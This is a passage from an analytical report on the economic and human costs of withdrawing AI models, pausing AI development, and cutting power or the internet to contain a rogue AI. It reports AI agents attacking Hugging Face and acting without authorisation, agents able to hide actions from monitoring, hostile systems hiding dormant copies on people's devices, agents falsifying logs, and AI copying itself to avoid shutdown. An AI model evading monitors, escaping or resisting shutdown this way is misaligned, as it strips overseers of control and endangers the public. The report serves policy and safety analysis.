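People rely on AI far more than they did during the Italian ban, particularly for programming. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counted 7.8 million code changes on GitHub labelled as co-authored by Claude, made by 185,517 people over 13 months. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), which covers five coding assistants, found a sharp increase from mid-2025. Both counts leave out private code and unlabelled AI-written code, so actual use is higher.

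A small experiment suggests how heavy users would manage without these tools. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, to stop using AI chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. Some put tasks off until the study was over, and others dropped them or accepted poorer work. An English teacher worked overtime or rearranged her schedule. A junior programmer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Several participants also gained a better understanding of their own work.

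The participants were heavier users than most people, which would exaggerate the effect. But one student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, and an unplanned withdrawal would affect people at their busiest times too.

Neither the diaries nor the code counts give a cost in money, but a simple formula gives a rough one:

daily loss = (workers who rely on the model) × (value of a day's work) × (share of output lost)

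The average American worker produces about $750 of output per working day. Suppose, as an illustration, that 10 million of them relied on one model. The result is proportional to that number.

| What users can do | Share of output lost | Loss per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a model that is nearly as good | 1% (assumed) | $75 million |
| Cope as Italian programmers did, on *Beyond Code*'s estimate | 8.7% | $650 million |
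| Postpone or abandon much of their work | 25% (assumed) | $1.9 billion |

The first row is the most plausible if officials withdraw a single model, because several companies sell close substitutes. Even the estimate in the last row is about a fifth of the $9.8 billion estimated earlier for a day-long regional blackout. But a withdrawal could last much longer than a blackout. One lasting twelve working days, about the length of the Fable 5 suspension, would cost $7.8 billion at the middle rate.

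People would make up some of the lost work later, so the true cost could be lower. It could also be higher, because the formula counts only people. A company may have software that sends requests to a model all day unattended, for example to answer customers or sort medical notes. That software would stop altogether unless somebody had prepared a second model. The shortage of spare AI chips could also slow a switch to a competitor.

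### Pauses that cost the developer

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. It stopped some research immediately and paused or delayed more over the following months. Separately, in August, it became concerned that Astra, a model it had not yet released, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance.

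The table also includes Anthropic's pauses. Reinforcement learning is the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Pretraining is the earlier, longer stage that gives a model its basic abilities.

| What stopped | When | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs in which leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the incident | Resumed one workload at a time |
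| OpenAI: parts of Astra's development and release | Announced 7 August | Release began in early September |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Smaller runs resumed first; the largest planned run, held back for longer, restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Disclosed 31 August | The training pause lasted several weeks; by November Anthropic had tightened its rules for evaluations |
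| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | From 20 September | Resumed 1 October |
| OpenAI: October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November, announced on the 30th | Will not start before January |

OpenAI described the August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the restart in *Path to Astra* (2026). Sources differ on when the September pause began. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* dates the decision to pause to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the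 pause lasted 11 days, which would mean it began on 20 September. Both could be right if OpenAI stopped one training run first and the rest later that week.

None of these pauses took away a product that customers were already using. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI stressed that the August pause did not cover customer-facing products. At most, outsiders had to wait some weeks longer for a better model, while the developer had to pay idle staff and delay sales.

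OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts thought the company had spent $4 million to $15 million on computing just to investigate the July attack. The new safeguards also have a continuing cost, as OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

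A developer that pauses alone also risks falling behind. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training. In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic still insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

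Anthropic's delay in November is therefore the more surprising decision, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted it, and the company had listed its shares only 11 days before the announcement. Anthropic put off pretraining by at least six weeks and stopped releasing new frontier models to the public. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued.

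These decisions are good evidence that developers will stop work on unreleased systems, but much weaker evidence that they would withdraw a popular model, because both withdrawals from customers, in Italy and the United States, followed a government order. OpenAI has said it would stop deploying a system it could not make safe enough, but the pauses of 2026 did not test that promise. The companies also kept selling their models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that staff at both companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones. OpenAI released new versions of existing models on 17 and 23 November, during that debate.

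Developers can stop a system quickly only if they notice the problem. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring software detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the rule is to pause the activity. Like the Texas grid operator's thresholds, the rule settles in advance what to do when nobody is sure. It is practical because a false alarm only interrupts some research.

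The rule does not help if the monitoring misses something. In October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

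## Why a national or global shutdown would cost more than regional blackouts suggest

Withdrawing an AI service leaves everything else running, and cutting the power to one campus leaves most things running, but a cut across a whole country would not. No rich country has gone through a national cut that lasted much more than a day, so any estimate has to start from smaller or shorter cases. To make them comparable, the table divides each cost by the number of people who lost power or connectivity and the number of days they went without it.

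| Case | People | Duration | Cost | Cost per person per day | Deaths per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | 50 million | 15 hours on average | $10 billion in 2024 money | $330 | 11 (New York City) |
| Texas power cuts, 2021 | About 18 million | 42 hours on average | $4.3–13.4 billion, outage only | $140–425 | 24 |
| Spanish blackout, 2025 | 49 million | About 10 hours | $1.8–5.1 billion | $90–250 | 3 to 4 |
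| First big California shutoff, 2019 | About 2 million | About 2 days | $0.7–2.5 billion | $175–625 | No estimate |
| Irish health computers, 2021 | 5 million | Up to 130 days | $120 million, official costs only | $0.20 | No estimate |
| Afghan internet and phones, 2025 | About 43 million | 2 days | $3–75 million | $0.03–0.90 | At least 0.3 |
| Iranian internet, 2026 | 92 million | 87 days | $3.2 billion | $0.40 | No estimate |
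| Puerto Rican blackout, 2017 | 3.3 million | 84 days on average, to year end | Hard to separate from hurricane damage | Unknown | 350–1,400 |

In the blackouts with a cost estimate, a day without power cost each person roughly what they normally produce in a day, or more. The Iranian and Afghan figures are far smaller, partly because those countries are poorer and partly because the electricity stayed on. Ireland's figure is low because the official total leaves out cancelled care.

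### Two weeks without power, by simple multiplication

Suppose the whole United States, with 340 million people, lost power for two weeks, and every day cost as much as in 2003:

$330 × 340 million people × 14 days ≈ $1.6 trillion

During a blackout that lasted at most 29 hours, New York City had 11 extra deaths per million people, or about 9 per million per day. At that rate, a two-week national blackout would kill about 44,000 Americans.

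The $1.6 trillion estimate might be too high. It is more than the $1.15 trillion that the country produces in two weeks, and lost output, which is only part of the cost, can't exceed that total. The surveys also suggest that people put a lower cost on each further day without power than on the first. But the multiplication behind the estimate leaves out several things that would make a national cut worse, and most of them affect lives and recovery more than they affect output during the two weeks.

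Backup is the simplest example of why the harm from a short blackout can't be multiplied to estimate the harm from a long one. A hospital with three days of fuel never loses power in a one-day blackout, but goes without it for eleven days in a two-week one. Phone masts, water pumps and cold stores also have backup that eventually runs out, so harm that barely appears in a short blackout can arrive all at once in a long one.

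In a regional blackout, tankers, generators and repair crews can come from places that still have power. If the whole country is dark, those places need their own tankers, generators and crews. Supermarkets hold a few days' worth of the food that sells fastest. When one region's warehouses stop, others can send lorries to restock its shops, but not if every warehouse has stopped.

Restarting a grid is also harder when no neighbouring grid is live, as in Portugal in 2025. Simple geometry suggests that larger blackouts make this worse. Doubling the width of the dark area roughly doubles its border with live grids but quadruples the number of customers inside, so each customer gets about half as much outside help.

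Finally, people have to trust that money and supplies will remain available. Spaniards who ran out of cash during the April 2025 blackout could expect their banks to open the next morning. In the second week of a national blackout, shopkeepers would have less reason to give credit and customers would have more reason to hoard. When Afghans lost only their communications, some rushed to buy food within two days.

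### How failures spread between sectors

Economists and engineers often estimate these knock-on losses with the inoperability input-output model. Haimes and Jiang proposed it in 2001, building on Wassily Leontief's tables of what each industry buys from the others. Haimes (2006), in *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems*, gives the basic equation:

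q = A\*q + c

Here q is the share of normal output that each sector loses, called its "inoperability", and c is the loss caused directly by the accident or the order. A\* is a table of how much each sector depends on the others. If its entry for telecom's dependence on electricity is 0.6, telecom loses 6% of its output for every 10% that electricity loses.

In an example with three sectors and invented numbers, a cut removes half of the electricity supply and affects nothing else directly. Electricity depends slightly on telecom, because control room operators have to reach power stations and repair crews. Food distribution depends on both.

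- Electricity: q₁ = 0.1q₂ + 0.5
- Telecom: q₂ = 0.6q₁
- Food distribution: q₃ = 0.5q₁ + 0.3q₂

The losses can be calculated in rounds, with each round's result feeding into the next. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) sets out the model this way.

| Round | Electricity | Telecom | Food distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loss only | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| 2 | 53% | 30% | 34% |
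| 3 | 53% | 32% | 36% |
| Final | 53.2% | 31.9% | 36.2% |

Algebra also gives the final row. Substituting the telecom equation into the electricity equation gives q₁ = 0.5 + 0.06q₁, so q₁ = 0.5 ÷ 0.94 = 0.532. For any number of sectors, the solution is q = (I − A\*)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix.

If electricity and telecom each normally produce $1 billion a day and food distribution $2 billion, the direct loss is $0.5 billion a day and the total is about $1.6 billion. The real ratio of total to direct loss may be similar. Anderson, Santos and Haimes (2007), in *A Risk-based Input-Output Methodology*, applied the model to the 2003 blackout, with inoperability of 26% on the first day, 20% on the second and 7% on the third. They estimated a loss of up to $6.53 billion, of which $2.12 billion came directly from lost power, according to Sprintson and Oughton (2025), in *Assessing the Sensitivities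 of Input-Output Methods*. Business services and finance were among the sectors that lost most. The total is reassuringly close to other estimates for 2003, but those are also rough, so the comparison isn't a strict test.

The model is linear, so doubling the direct loss always doubles the total loss. If the cut removed all of the electricity in the example, the equations would put electricity's loss at an impossible 106%. A fixed table of dependences also can't represent batteries running out, so an analyst has to change the table partway through. Suppose that after two days telecom's dependence on electricity rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and food distribution's rises from 0.5 to 0.7. With the same direct loss of 50%, food distribution then loses 53% of its output instead of 36%.

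Haimes lists other limits of the model. For example, it ignores substitution, such as a shop buying from a different wholesaler. Sprintson and Oughton cite research in which models of this type overestimated losses by as much as 41%, and other work in which changing the assumptions about inventories doubled the estimate. In their own tests, the choice of data alone could change the result by about half. Estimates of the inputs also vary. Sprintson and Oughton put the electricity that Texas lost in 2021 at nearly 4 million megawatt-hours over 14 days, four times the amount cut on the grid operator's orders.

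A more basic problem is also that most versions treat a disaster as a fall in demand, whereas a power cut stops firms from producing. Converting lost production into lost demand can count the same loss twice.

These faults matter most for small outages. After a local blackout, the shop can use another wholesaler, so the model's estimate of the loss is too high. In a national blackout, the other wholesaler has no power either, so assuming no substitution is much closer to the truth. An analyst who corrected the model using evidence from local blackouts would therefore underestimate the cost of a national one.

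The model alone isn't enough to show that a national shutdown would cost more per person than a regional one. Haimes used it to estimate the cost of a one-week security alert at the highest level, including a lingering fall in consumer spending, at $6.3 billion for the Newark area, $50 billion for greater New York and $209 billion for the whole country. The national loss was only about four times the loss for greater New York, though the country had about 16 times as many people. The argument for a higher cost per person nationally depends on the loss of outside help, which these figures don't measure.

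*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's account of accidents in tightly coupled systems, which have too little slack in time or capacity for people to detect and correct an error. Jackson is writing about accidents that AI causes, but the point applies equally to cutting power or connectivity to stop an AI system. For example, engineers can repair a telephone exchange before the power stations need it only if the exchange's batteries last long enough.

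### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

The best evidence on a long blackout comes from Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the grid on 20 September 2017. Some customers waited about 11 months for power. The government at first counted 64 deaths, and estimates of the true toll range from about 1,100 to 4,600.

Santos-Lozada and Howard compared recorded deaths with those in the same months of earlier years and found 1,139 more than expected by the end of December. Researchers at George Washington University also used death records, but adjusted for age, sex and season, and for the many people who had left the island. A smaller population should have fewer deaths, so a count that matches earlier years still includes excess deaths. They estimated 2,098 excess deaths by the end of December (95% interval 1,872 to 2,315) and 2,975 by the end of February 2018 (2,658 to 3,290). The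 government adopted 2,975 as its official toll.

Kishore and colleagues, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households about deaths, rather than using death records, and applied the resulting death rate to the whole island. They estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of December, with an interval of 793 to 8,498. The interval is so wide because the households reported only 38 deaths after the hurricane. The George Washington estimate, which lies well inside that interval, is the most reliable of the three because it uses every recorded death and allows for migration.

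The survey is more useful for explaining why people died. Households went without electricity for 84 days on average, without water for 68 and without mobile coverage for 41. Relatives blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care. Many people could not get medicines, power their breathing equipment or find an open clinic. If the same share applied to the 2,098 deaths, interrupted care would account for about 700 of them. Relatives may have misjudged the cause, though, and the storm also disrupted care by blocking roads and damaging hospitals.

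Puerto Rico's 2,098 deaths, divided by 3.3 million people and 84 days, come to 7.6 deaths per million people per day without power. The rate was about 9 in New York in 2003 and about 8 in Spain in 2025. By this estimate, Puerto Rico's daily death rate over three months was no higher than the rate in blackouts lasting hours, which is evidence that deaths don't have to accelerate as an outage goes on. The lower and higher estimates of Puerto Rico's death toll would give rates of about 4 and 17.

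But Puerto Rico had a great deal of help from the mainland, which sent fuel, generators and line crews by ship and aircraft. Hospitals and water plants had priority for generators, and about 8% of the population had left by February. If a whole country lost power, it would have no unaffected region to send supplies or take people in. Puerto Rico's experience therefore supports estimating the cost of a long blackout by simple multiplication when there is outside help, but it is little evidence for doing so when there is none.

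### What national planners expect

*What Happens During a Blackout* (2011), by the German parliament's technology assessment office, examines a power failure of about two weeks across several German states, with much less help available. Telephones and the internet fail within hours or days. Medical care is badly reduced after 24 hours and largely breaks down by the end of the first week, even with help from elsewhere in the region. Food shops empty within days because they can't restock fast enough or run their tills.

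The office expected the links between banks, clearing houses and exchanges to keep running for a long time on emergency power, but payments would fail at cash machines and shop tills. The office concluded that after a few days the authorities could no longer guarantee essential supplies across the affected area, and that the result would come close to a national catastrophe.

These are judgements about how services depend on one another, and nobody has observed such a blackout in Germany. Puerto Rico's experience suggests that people adapt better than the report implies, at least when supplies keep arriving. But payments and medical records rely much more on networks now than in 2011.

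*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, estimates the cost of a similar event. In its scenario, attackers use malware to damage 50 generators in the north-eastern United States, and 93 million people lose power, some for less than 24 hours and others for weeks. The American economy loses $243 billion over several years, or about $2,600 for each person cut off. In the most extreme version, with 100 damaged generators and a longer outage, the loss exceeds $1 trillion. These totals are not forecasts, because Lloyd's wrote the scenario to test insurers against an improbable disaster.

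Britain's *National Risk Register* (2025) includes a total failure of the transmission system, in which every customer in Great Britain loses power at once and without warning. By the end of 2026, Britain's grid operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. If the grid's equipment is intact, five days is a more realistic estimate of the outage's length than two weeks. But the restoration standard is meant for outages that everybody wants to end as soon as possible, and officials might have to keep the power off if they cut it to stop an AI system.

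Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, explains why a shutdown could last a long time. He separates containment, which stops the system from acting, from neutralisation, which removes it. If officials restore power or networks before they have removed the system, it can act again. A hostile system might have hidden dormant copies on ordinary people's devices, set to restart once the news showed that restrictions were easing. The length of the cut would then depend on how long the search took. If there were twice as many machines to search, the cut might have to be longer as well as wider, and both would raise the cost.

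Gruetzemacher also expects a sudden jump in scale. An incident too big for one data centre probably involves many copies or agents, so shutting down two or three more buildings is unlikely to be enough. If he is right, officials would have few options between a cheap cut and a very expensive one.

### Could anyone switch off the whole world?

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do alone and quickly against a system that had spread around the world and threatened human survival. He left out power cuts to data centres because they are local. Two of the remaining options are physical off-switches on a global scale.

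One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions, spaced out to let the atmosphere recover. Even then, data centre walls might protect the machines inside, while the pulse wrecked the power grids people need. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer considers the option highly unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances.

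The other is to shut down the internet. He examines three ways of doing it:

| Method | What it would require | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes between networks | Control of nearly all the largest backbone companies, many of them outside the United States | A capable AI might set up routes through smaller networks |
| Shut down the root of the domain name system, which turns web names into numerical addresses | Control of 12 operators, nine of them based in the United States | Stored copies keep working for about a day, and an AI can use numerical addresses directly |
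| Disconnect internet exchanges and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Private links and satellites remain |

Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest internet exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but not all of it. Iran could disconnect itself largely through one state company, but no organization has similar control over the global internet. Vermeer judges the domain name system the easiest target, but people depend on domain names far more than a capable AI would. Every method would at best contain the system, and people would then have to find it without the internet.

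Vermeer expects "massive economic harm" from an unprepared shutdown but does not estimate it. The formula for national shutdowns can be used for a very rough global estimate. The world produces about $320 billion a day. If 3.4% of that depended on the internet, the share implied by the NetBlocks figure for Iran, a two-week shutdown would cost about $150 billion. But Iran kept its domestic network running for most of its long shutdown. A global cut would also stop card payments, freight bookings and many hospital systems, as the smaller Afghan cut did. If half of output stopped for two weeks, the loss would be about $2.2 trillion. The actual loss could be anywhere between these figures, since nobody has measured what a modern economy produces without any internet.

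There is even less evidence about deaths. Gruetzemacher thinks an emergency shutdown of power and production would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. Billions is a plausible count of the people who would lose something, but it is not an estimate of how many would die. He also reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, so the two sources are not fully independent.

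### Why a planned cut could be cheaper

Most of these figures come from accidents, storms and imagined attacks. Officials who planned a cut could avoid some of the damage. They might choose a mild week and fill hospital fuel tanks and water towers beforehand. No generators would burn out, so the grid could restart sooner than in the Lloyd's scenario.

Advance notice alone reduced the expected losses of larger businesses by 28% in Brattle's Texas survey. Exemptions also reduce losses, particularly for sectors that many others depend on. In Haimes's model of a national security alert, keeping open 1% more of the country's "non-essential" businesses saved about $13 billion a week. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing food supplies, medicine supply chains and spare power capacity in advance, which would reduce the harm whatever the cause of the blackout.

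Suppose that exemptions keep a fifth of the economy running, notice reduces the remaining loss by 28%, and firms later catch up on a quarter of what is left. The two-week American total falls from $1.6 trillion to about $0.7 trillion:

$1.6 trillion × 0.80 × 0.72 × 0.75 ≈ $0.7 trillion

Only the 28% comes from evidence, and it comes from one-hour outages.

All three savings have limits in an AI emergency. Advance notice could also warn the AI system. Exemptions could leave it somewhere to run, because the sites most worth exempting, such as hospitals and telephone networks, contain many computers. Catching up gets harder as the cut gets longer. Spanish firms could make up for a lost day with some overtime, but a factory that lost two weeks and then ran 10% above its normal rate would need 20 weeks to recover the output, provided its customers had waited.

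## Why decision-makers wait, and when a threat to switch off is believable

Cutting off one AI campus for a day might cost a few hundred million dollars, and blacking out the United States for two weeks might cost more than a trillion. Before giving the order, officials also have to judge how likely the threat is to be real, how much harm it would do, and whether the cut would stop it.

### The break-even probability

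Suppose a cut has a collateral cost of *C* and a chance *e* of working. If the threat is real and nobody stops it, the loss is *L*. With *p* as the probability that the threat is real, the expected costs are:

- Cutting: C + p(1 − e)L
- Not cutting: pL

The two are equal at the break-even probability, which the California example calculated for a cut that was certain to work:

p\* = C ÷ (e × L)

If the probability of the threat is higher than p\*, cutting has the lower expected cost. The table uses the earlier estimates of C, plus $13.7 million for each expected death in the region and the country. It assumes that every cut has a 50% chance of working, and the values of L are also assumptions, since nobody knows what an out-of-control AI system would do. At $13.7 million per death, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,300 deaths and $100 trillion to about 7.3 million.

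| Cut | C | p\* if L is $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One campus, one day | $326 million | 0.7% | 0.07% | 0.007% | 0.0007% |
| One region, one day | $12 billion | 24% | 2.4% | 0.24% | 0.024% |
| United States, two weeks | $2.2 trillion | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | 44% | 4.4% |

A campus cut is worth making on very weak evidence, even if copies of the system probably already exist outside the campus. If the chance of success were 5% instead of 50%, p\* for a $1 trillion threat would still be only 0.7%.

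The table compares each cut with doing nothing, which makes the broad cuts look better than they are. Suppose the campus cut has a 50% chance of stopping a $1 trillion threat and the regional cut has a 70% chance. Compared with doing nothing, the regional cut breaks even if the threat has a 1.7% chance of being real. But officials could cut off the campus alone, and choosing the regional cut instead means spending another $11.7 billion to raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points. That extra spending breaks even only if the threat has a 5.8% chance of being real.

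If L is large enough, the formula favors a blackout even when the threat is very unlikely. If the threat were the death of all 340 million Americans, L would be about $4,700 trillion, and a two-week national blackout would break even at roughly one chance in 1,000. But officials who acted on alarms that weak would black out the country about 1,000 times for each real threat. The formula also treats C as fixed, although C would be higher for a second national blackout because hospitals and food stores would already be depleted. A blackout might also cause a catastrophe, such as a nuclear accident. Nobody can reliably tell a probability of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000 for an event that has never happened.

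Gruetzemacher proposes a simpler rule, under which officials would use a type of measure once the incident had done roughly as much damage as the measure would. The rule is easy to apply and prevents gross overreaction. But a cut can prevent only future harm, so officials who waited for $12 billion of damage before blacking out a region could act far too late.

### When waiting is worthwhile

Waiting gives investigators time to find out whether the threat is real, but it also gives an AI system time to copy itself elsewhere, which makes a later cut less likely to work.

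Suppose officials put the chance of a $1 trillion threat at 10%. A regional cut now would prevent an expected loss of $50 billion and cost $12 billion, for a net gain of $38 billion. If they wait a day and learn for certain whether the threat is real, they will have to pay the $12 billion only if it is. With e′ as the chance that the later cut works, waiting is better if:

e′ > e − (1 − p)C ÷ (pL)

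For the regional cut, the right-hand side is 0.39, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance of success, initially 50%, stays at 39% or higher. For the campus cut, it would have to stay above 49.7%. Officials should therefore make a cheap cut first and investigate afterwards, but may have good reason to delay an expensive one. The example overstates the case for waiting, because investigators will rarely be certain after one day and a real threat could do damage in the meantime.

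### Ohio, 2003: the cut that nobody made

The 2003 blackout shows how quickly the chance to make a small cut can disappear. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, disconnecting 500 to 1,000 megawatts (MW) of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have prevented the line failure that started the cascade. By 16:05, the cut needed was 1,500 MW. The line failed at 16:05:57, after which no cut would have been enough, and the blackout disconnected about 40 times that 1,500 MW.

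If those 1,500 MW had stayed off for four hours, customers would have gone without 6,000 megawatt-hours. At Brattle's Texas values, that would have cost between $81 million and $214 million, compared with about $10 billion for the blackout in the same year's prices. A cut that was sure to prevent a blackout would have been worthwhile if the chance of one was at least 1% to 2%.

The operators at FirstEnergy, the local utility, had the authority to cut customers off, a duty to do so in an emergency, and written procedures for it. They never considered doing so because their alarms had failed without their noticing, and they did not know they were in an emergency. Over the next hour and a half, a neighbouring utility, the regional grid coordinator and a nuclear power station all called to report problems, but the operators thought the trouble was on somebody else's network. They worked in separate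 rooms, kept separate handwritten logs and had never practised for an emergency on a simulator.

FirstEnergy's neighbours saw more of the problem but could do less about it, because only FirstEnergy could cut off customers in Cleveland. At 15:35 the utility AEP noticed an overloaded line and asked for a 350 MW reduction in the power trades that used it. Such requests were usually for 25 to 50 MW, so staff were still checking why this one was so large when the line failed. The reduction would have made little difference. At 15:56 the grid operator PJM warned FirstEnergy that another line was over its emergency limit, but FirstEnergy, which used a higher limit for that line, could not confirm this.

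Even a prompt decision might have been slow to carry out, because FirstEnergy could disconnect few of its circuits remotely and planned to send crews to switch the others by hand.

The Ohio case is therefore good evidence that the authority to cut power is useless without a working alarm, but only weak evidence that people hesitate to make a damaging cut. In Texas in 2021, operators could see the grid's frequency and ordered cuts within minutes. If an AI agent falsified its logs, officials would be in much the same position as FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio, with outsiders reporting trouble that didn't appear on their own screens.

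### What players asked for in RAND's exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises called "Robot Insurgency" that RAND ran from spring 2025. Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. For two hours they played the president's senior national security advisers.

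In the first half, a cyberattack of unknown origin had taken over vehicles, drones, and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

The players first wanted to know who was responsible for the attack, because the best responses were incompatible. They wanted to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait if it had attacked, but they needed its help to lock down networks if a rogue AI system was responsible. But they thought some measures made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that might be compromised.

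All four groups wanted to shut down particular systems rather than everything, but they did not know whether anyone could. They asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, and for estimates of how emergency measures would affect the rest of society. They lacked both e and C. Two groups also discussed whether building shutdown switches into many products would threaten security and civil rights.

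Not knowing who had attacked made it harder for the players to choose a response, but they favoured more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive, because they did not know whether another attack was coming.

The exercises are better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what they would order, because no real hospital lost power and no player had to defend the decision afterwards. The scenario also began with a visible attack and 26 deaths, and later made the cause certain. A real warning might come without visible harm or a certain cause. Smith and colleagues report the themes of the discussions, but not how many players would have ordered a broad shutdown.

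### Why officials wait longer than the formula implies

The formula covers costs to society, but officials also have to consider the consequences for themselves. Suppose an official expects to take all the blame for a cut but only a fifth of the blame for a disaster, because the developer and regulators would share it. The official's own break-even probability is then five times higher, rising from 2.4% to 12% for a regional cut and a $1 trillion threat.

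An official may gain little from ordering a cut that works, because people can see the cancelled operations and spoiled food but not the disaster it prevented. The cut can therefore look just like a false alarm.

Ordering an evacuation involves a similar choice. Before Hurricane Katrina in August 2005, Mayor Ray Nagin of New Orleans urged people to leave but did not make evacuation mandatory until less than a day before landfall. City lawyers had been considering whether the city would be liable for closing hotels and other businesses. A congressional committee later concluded that the incomplete evacuation led to deaths.

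Officials are usually blamed for inaction only after a disaster. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators publicly faulted FirstEnergy for failing to disconnect part of its system. California's largest utility began large-scale power cuts only after it faced enormous claims for earlier fires. Such blame teaches people to act sooner next time, but that is little use if the first disaster is the one they most needed to prevent.

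Fear of false alarms is another reason to wait. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warn that because officials have no agreed definition of loss of control, people may "cry wolf" over lesser incidents and others may stop taking the danger seriously. Research on natural disasters gives mixed support for this. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. But when the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied South Carolina residents who had been through an unnecessary hurricane evacuation, few gave it as a reason for ignoring the next order. A false alarm that blacked out a region would harm people far more than an unnecessary evacuation, so it would probably do more damage to trust.

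The public may be more willing to accept a cut than officials expect. Frazier cites a September 2026 poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted AI development paused. But it is much easier to support a pause that affects AI laboratories than to accept losing power at home.

Shared authority causes further delay. If a developer, a data-centre operator, a utility and a government department must all agree, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing in time, the chance that all four do is 41%. This assumes they decide independently. In practice, each might wait for another to go first, which would lower the chance further.

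### When others would believe the threat

A credible threat to cut power or connectivity might make the cut unnecessary. But if carrying out a threat would badly hurt the people who made it, others will doubt that they would do it, even if they clearly could. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem for nuclear weapons in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966).

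By this reasoning, a threat to cut off one campus is credible in almost any serious emergency, because carrying it out would cost little. Others will believe a threat to black out the country only if they expect officials to be nearly certain of an enormous danger.

Schelling described several ways to make a threat more believable when carrying it out would also hurt whoever makes it. One is to give up the choice in advance. The American garrison in West Berlin was too small to stop a Soviet invasion, but its soldiers would have died in one, and the United States could then hardly have stayed out of the war. A law requiring a utility to disconnect a campus under certain conditions would work similarly. Another way is to divide the threat into steps small enough to carry out, so that others see the early ones happen and expect the rest.

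A threat also has to include a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. If officials shut down every developer that reported an incident, developers would have less reason to report the next one.

These threats would work best against people. A developer that expects to lose its data centre for a week has good reason to disable a dangerous model itself first. Gruetzemacher thinks credible measures could also deter an AI system, because a system considering whether to seize control would be less sure of succeeding. This assumes the system plans ahead, knows about the threat and cares about staying in operation. Such a system might respond by copying itself sooner. Gruetzemacher also accepts that a system might take large risks anyway if it expected its developer to replace it soon. Deterrence would not work if people had lost control through an accident, such as many simple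 agents interacting too fast to supervise, because no system would be deciding whether to seize control.

### Dependence on AI

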